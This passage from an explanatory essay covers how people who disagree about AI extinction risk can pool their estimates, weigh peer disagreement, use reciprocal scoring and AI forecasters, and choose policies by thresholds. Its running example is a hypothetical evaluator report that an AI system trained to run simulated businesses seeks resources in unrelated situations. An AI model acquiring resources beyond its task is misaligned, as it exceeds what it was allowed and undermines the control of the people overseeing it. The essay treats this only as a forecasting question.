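5. For each event, privately write down its probability, your risk estimate if it happens and your risk estimate if it doesn't. Check that the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities, average to your present one.
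6. Compare the numbers. Keep the events whose probability you disagree about most and which would move at least one of you a long way. List red flags separately.
7. Define each remaining event so that the moderator can decide whether it has happened. Describe to each other what a borderline case would look like, and estimate the risk if two of the events happen together.
8. Publish the predictions or give the moderator a dated copy. When a question resolves, write down your new estimate and how much of the change came from the answer rather than from other news.

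Suppose Elena puts the risk at 2% and Farid puts it at 20%. They consider whether, by the end of 2028, an outside evaluator will report that an AI system trained to run simulated businesses also seeks resources in unrelated situations. Elena gives this a 10% chance and Farid 60%. If it happens, Elena will raise her risk estimate to 8% and Farid will raise his to 28%. If it doesn't, Elena will lower hers to 1.3% and Farid will lower his to 8%.

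With the compromise probability of 29%, the expected gap is 0.29 × 20 + 0.71 × 6.7, or about 10.5 points, compared with 18 now. Their odds now differ by a factor of about 12. That factor will fall to about 4.5 if the evaluator reports the behaviour and about 6.4 if not, so the question is worth defining carefully.

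## Deciding how far to move toward people who disagree

Elena and Farid have found a question whose answer would bring their estimates closer, but they may not have that answer for two years. Until then, each has to decide how much it matters that an informed and honest person disagrees. They could move toward each other, look for an outside judge, or find decisions that don't depend on who is right.

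### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event if three conditions are met:

- They have a common prior, meaning they would have given the same probabilities before either had any evidence.
- Both update by Bayes' rule.
- Their present probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

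People who disagree don't have to tell each other their evidence. Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and Hana and Ivo win if it is a 3 or a 4. Hana learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ivo learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. The card is a 1.

Hana says 1/3, because one of her three possible cards wins. She would have said the same if she had been told 4–6, so Ivo still thinks the card could be anything from 1 to 4, and he says 1/2. If Hana had been told 4–6, she would know from his answer that the card was the 4, and she would say 100%. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Ivo concludes that the card isn't the 4 and moves to 1/3 as well.

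The proof generalises this. In every situation that Hana and Ivo commonly know to be possible, Hana must arrive at the same probability whatever she has seen, or Ivo couldn't be sure of it. The common prior must therefore assign the event that probability across the whole set of those situations. The same argument applies to Ivo's probability, and since they share one prior, the two probabilities must be equal.

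In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that exchanging estimates like this leads to agreement when the number of possibilities is finite. Scott Aaronson later showed that approximate agreement takes surprisingly few messages, so lack of time is a weak reason for continuing to disagree.

After eight weeks, the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project were still split into two groups, with medians of 0.12% and 20%. At least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed, and probably all three did. The two groups started from different historical comparisons, so they had different priors. People also don't update perfectly. And if Farid suspects that Elena would say 2% whatever she had seen, he learns nothing when she repeats it.

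Different priors may not justify a lasting disagreement either. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson argued that a person should ask where her prior came from. If upbringing or temperament could just as easily have given her the other person's prior, she needs a reason to think her own is more accurate.

The theorem shows that a stable disagreement has a cause, such as different starting points, faulty reasoning or distrust. It doesn't imply that anyone should move to the middle. Agreement also doesn't make people right, since Hana and Ivo agree on 1/3 although the card has already lost.

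### Meeting halfway or trusting the reasons

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally likely to get it right. In David Christensen's example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic mentally calculate each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. On this **conciliatory view**, neither friend may dismiss the other's answer simply because it conflicts with her own calculation, since that calculation is itself in doubt.

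Adam Elga defended a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose a person favours her own answer whenever she and a peer disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right more often and was the better judge, without having checked any of the answers. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that she shouldn't have favoured her own answers.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person correctly says 20% while the other misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both will say 50% and count as equally reasonable, even though only one of them reasoned well. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argued that the person who judged the evidence correctly may keep her view. He later accepted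 that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but held that it must be weighed together with the original evidence and doesn't replace it.

Kelly's view is hard to apply. Both people think they have read the evidence correctly, so both will stand firm, including the one who is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of her argument can't tell by introspection whether she is the one who should stand firm under Kelly's view.

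For AI risk, the two views are closer than they seem, because Elga limits when his applies. He discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and many connected moral and factual questions. Neither considers the other a peer on the subject, so his rule doesn't require them to meet halfway. Elena and Farid may be in the same position if they disagree about timelines, whether AI systems seek power, and how well governments respond. But this exception is easy to abuse, since anyone can stop counting an opponent as a peer by listing more things they think the opponent gets wrong. A fairer test uses only facts that both accept, such as how long each has studied the question and how well each has forecast related events.

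### The dispute over modesty

AI risk researchers have had this debate too. Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) argues that a person should give her own opinion no more weight than she would if it came from someone else with the same qualifications. On this view, she can still work out what she thinks, but she should act on the combined view of everyone competent to judge.

Yudkowsky argued against such deference in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was damaging the economy by creating too little money. A modest person would have assumed that the central bankers knew better, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they didn't suffer personally if they were wrong. When the bank later changed course, he took the results as support for his view. He concluded that before deferring to a group of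 experts, one should ask whether they have good incentives to find the truth.

The example supports his case less than it seems to, because he was siding with some economists against others. It shows that choosing between experts takes judgement, which a modest person can accept. It is also a single success, and he chose it after he knew the result.

His stronger point about AI is that modesty requires choosing whom to defer to. The median estimate was 5% among the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 and 0.38% among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The questions differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large. Someone who wants to defer must first decide whether knowledge of the technology or skill at forecasting counts for more, and people who know the field disagree about that too.

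If a researcher examines an able opponent's reasons and finds them weak, but the opponent remains unconvinced, that is some evidence that the researcher misjudged the reasons, since people are overconfident and usually give advice too little weight. Some researchers say that the disagreement itself gives them no further evidence at that point, which would be true if they could be sure they had judged the reasons well. A bystander who can't assess the arguments has even less justification for picking a side and adopting its confidence.

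Soares questioned the practical value of these debates in a 2023 post called *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me*. The record mostly supports him, since neither the MIRI discussions of 2021 nor the 2023 project brought people much closer. This is a reason to spend less time arguing, but it doesn't justify either side in keeping its estimate unchanged, because a person can stop debating and still allow for the chance that her opponent is right.

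### Two ways to average 0.12% and 20%

Someone who gives the sceptic and the worried researcher equal weight still has to choose how to combine their estimates. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%

The same choice arises when each person moves only part of the way:

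| Weight on the other's estimate | Sceptic, arithmetic | Worried researcher, arithmetic | Sceptic, geometric | Worried researcher, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 0.12% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 15% | 0.45% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

If a sceptic and a worried researcher each take an arithmetic mean that gives the other's estimate a weight of a quarter, the sceptic's estimate rises by a factor of more than 40, while the worried researcher's falls by only a quarter. If they use the geometric mean of their odds instead, with the same weights, both researchers' odds change by the same factor, in opposite directions.

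The argument for the **arithmetic mean** is based on the law of total probability. If exactly one of two models is right, and each has a 50% chance of being right, the risk is 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10%. The same reasoning applies to a model that might be unsound.

The usual argument for the **geometric mean of odds** is that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating. For example, the earlier finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 raised the two estimates to 0.6% and 56%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 8%, and so does updating the pooled 1.7%. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 36% and updating first gives 28%.

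However, the second arithmetic figure wrongly keeps the weights equal after the finding. The finding favours the worried researcher's model, so that model's weight should rise from 50% to 64%. With the new weights, updating first also gives 36%. The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent too, as long as the weights change with the evidence.

The geometric mean has the better record on ordinary forecasting questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues found that a method based on averaging log odds beat the ordinary average on questions about world events. Those questions resolved soon, and few of them involved probabilities as small as a sceptic's. With probabilities that small, one extreme answer can control the result. If the sceptic had said 0.0000001%, as one participant in the 2023 project did, the geometric mean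 would be 0.0016%, and if the sceptic had said zero, it would be zero whatever the other person said. The arithmetic mean would still be 10% in both cases. Its weakness is that it hardly changes whether the sceptic's estimate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

The better rule depends on why the two people differ. If they share a model but have made separate noisy guesses, the geometric mean is reasonable. If they hold rival models and the combined number will guide a decision, the arithmetic mean is better, and most of the effort should go into choosing the weights. Someone who gives the worried researcher's model a 10% chance of being right gets a weighted average of 2.1%, which is much closer to the geometric mean than to the 10% that equal weights give.

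### Why copied opinions count for less

Neither mean accounts for whether the opinions are independent. Suppose everyone starts from a base rate of 1%, and two researchers each arrive at an estimate of 5%. If each found independent evidence, each piece has a likelihood ratio of about 5.2, and someone who knows both should multiply the base-rate odds by 5.2 twice, which gives about 21%. If the second researcher copied the first, the estimate should be 5%. Both means give 5% in either case.

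Some forecasters correct for this by pushing the average further from 50%. That would be wrong here, because it would lower an average of 5% when the evidence supports a higher number. The correction has to move the average away from the starting point, and people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about the starting point.

With larger groups, a simple formula shows how much repetition costs. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as this many independent estimates:

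n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more researchers with equally correlated errors can never raise that number above two. An outsider who compares camps by counting their members will therefore give too much weight to the camp with closer social ties.

Averaging over independent sources is better than averaging over people. If nine people say 20%, eight of them because they trust the ninth, and a tenth person says 1%, the average over people is about 18% and the average over sources is 10.5%. A copied opinion still adds some evidence if the person who copied it checked the argument and would have rejected a bad one.

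### Reciprocal scoring

Weights would be easier to choose if there were a way to identify good forecasters of extinction, but nobody can score such a forecast in time. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, a preprint, proposed a substitute that scores people on how well they predict other skilled forecasters. It works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have resolved.
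2. They divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize.

If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work hard and get close to the truth oneself. The preprint contains a simple model of this. A forecaster cares about being right, with strength α, and about matching the others, with strength π. Her best forecast is then:

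(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If she expects the others to be right on average, the two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes.

People working on AI risk know that they disagree, which can distort what they report when a prize rewards matching another team's forecast. A worried researcher who puts the risk at 20%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth will report 5.75%. Karger and colleagues reply that people have little reason to expect a panel with a strong record to be biased. This is less reassuring for AI, where skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress.

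The paper itself describes other weak points. Suppose three forecasters predict deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes her answer alone loses the prize. The method therefore needs at least one forecaster who is known to work hard whatever the others do.

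Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks. The suggested remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with evidence such as an untranslated article, but much less with an argument that most of the team has heard and rejected.

#### What the two tests found

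In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, about matters such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly promised one group prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a control group that prizes would go to people drawn at random. The scores are in standard deviations, and lower means smaller errors:

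| Group | People | Median score, best estimates | Median score, full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

When participants gave best estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring (p = 0.40) and better than no scoring (p = 0.001). It did slightly worse than ordinary scoring when they had to give full ranges (p = 0.03). But the superforecasters they tried to match were competing for accuracy prizes. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast well when they try to match a panel that is rewarded for accuracy. A panel forecasting extinction would not have that incentive.

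The second test is closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. They ranked the strict three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

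The two teams' forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly, and they agreed with each other but were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported nearly 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the count had already reached 317,000 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes submitted forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by 15% on average.

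#### Who predicted the others best

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. If this skill reflects good judgement, the finding supports the sceptics.

But the result could also appear without any difference in judgement. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could score well just by assuming that everyone agreed with her. In a tournament full of worried researchers, the same habit would make the most worried participants look like the best judges. To separate the two explanations, organisers could run the exercise in groups with different median estimates and see whether the same people do well in all of them.

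Despite these problems, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, both for long-range risks and for judging questions, explanations and policies. It is probably better than not paying people for effort. A variant may suit AI risk better. In a study of policy toward China, Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters could predict what each school would say. Elena and Farid could likewise each predict the sceptics' median and the worried researchers' median separately, which would test whether they understand both models without rewarding them for joining the majority.

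### AI forecasters as outside judges

An AI system could seem like a neutral judge, since it has no career in the field and can answer hundreds of questions a day. The best-known test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and the other half are about events that people also forecast on public prediction markets and forecasting sites.

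The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points and projected that the systems would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems probably had. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions. The p-value for the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters are equally accurate was 0.41, and the values for systems from Google DeepMind and xAI were 0.14 to 0.16. The data therefore don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that there is none. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

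The superforecasters in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and the newest systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this dispute, but the institute itself acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

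A more serious criticism is that systems may copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the answers of one older system, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating the price were from Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

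Dominus also compared the benchmark's own basic AI systems with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The best systems do their own research, so they may lose less without a price. But there is no well-informed market on human extinction, so a system that relies on prices would have no good price to copy.

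Other contests make it more credible that AI systems roughly match human forecasters on short questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reversed his earlier view that such systems couldn't compete with the best people, but called such tournament results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

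This contest also tests Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical model. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because such events are largely unpredictable and trained people already forecast them about as well as possible. Equal performance fits their prediction. A large, lasting lead for AI would count against it and make it more plausible that AI can far exceed people at other kinds of judgement.

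#### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

Estimating AI risk is a different task from forecasting an election a few weeks away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes several gaps in what anyone has tested:

- **Conditional questions**, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments require outside testing. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions.
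- **Causal questions**, such as whether the testing itself would lower the risk. Governments might require it only when the danger is already high, so a correct conditional forecast could make a useful policy look harmful.
- **AI progress**, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year.
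- **Long-term questions**, for which there is hardly any evidence even about people.

Telling a system to reason from the other side's model doesn't seem to help. According to the institute's staff, a system told to assume fast AI progress raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what that assumption implies.

People may also reject an outside judge as soon as it disagrees with them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China are to agree to a treaty that slows AI down and is enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports efforts to get such a treaty, set the answers aside because the question fell outside the range where these systems have been tested. That is a sound reason, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject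 the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. People can avoid this problem by agreeing which questions the judge may answer before anyone sees its answers.

Elena and Farid could use an AI forecaster for their crux, which resolves by the end of 2028, and keep their own estimates of extinction risk given each outcome. They would then rely on the forecaster only for a kind of question on which others can check its record. Suppose it gives a 25% chance that the evaluator will report resource-seeking, where Elena had said 10% and Farid 60%. If both accept 25%, Elena's overall estimate of extinction risk becomes 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 1.3%, or about 3%, and Farid's becomes 0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 8%, or 13%. The gap between them shrinks from 18 percentage points to 10.

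### Decisions that don't need agreement

Two people can often agree on what to do while their estimates stay far apart. A precaution is worth taking when the risk is above a threshold:

threshold = cost / (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk the precaution removes)

The figures in this table are invented, with each cost given as a share of the loss:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Sceptic at 0.12% | Worried researcher at 20% |
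|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new AI systems | 0.005% | 10% | 0.05% | Worth it | Worth it |
| A two-year pause in development | 1% | 20% | 5% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| A permanent ban | 15% | 50% | 30% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The sceptic and the worried researcher can stop arguing about testing and the ban, because their estimates are on the same side of the threshold for each policy. They need to settle how large the risk is only to decide on the pause. The choice of pooling rule also matters only for the pause, since the arithmetic mean of 10% supports it and the geometric result of 1.7% doesn't.

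Each person should calculate the threshold separately, because people who disagree about the risk often disagree about the remedy too. If the sceptic thinks testing would remove only 1% of the risk, her threshold rises to 0.5% and she should oppose testing. Counting all future generations, rather than only people alive today, makes the loss larger and the threshold lower. Side effects also change the threshold, which is lower for testing that also catches ordinary faults and higher for a pause that lets a less careful developer take the lead.

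When two people's estimates fall on either side of a threshold, they may still both accept a conditional plan. Suppose the threshold for supporting a pause is 5%. Elena's estimate is 2%, so she opposes a pause today, while Farid's is 20%, so he supports one. If the evaluator reports that the AI system seeks resources, their estimates will rise to 8% and 28%, and both will want the pause. They can therefore agree now on a law that starts the pause automatically after such a report. Elena thinks there is only a 10% chance that this will happen, and by then she would consider the pause worthwhile. Farid gets less than he wants, because without a report there would be no pause, even though his estimate of 8% would still be above the threshold. But he thinks the report is more likely than not, and Elena wouldn't agree to an immediate pause anyway.
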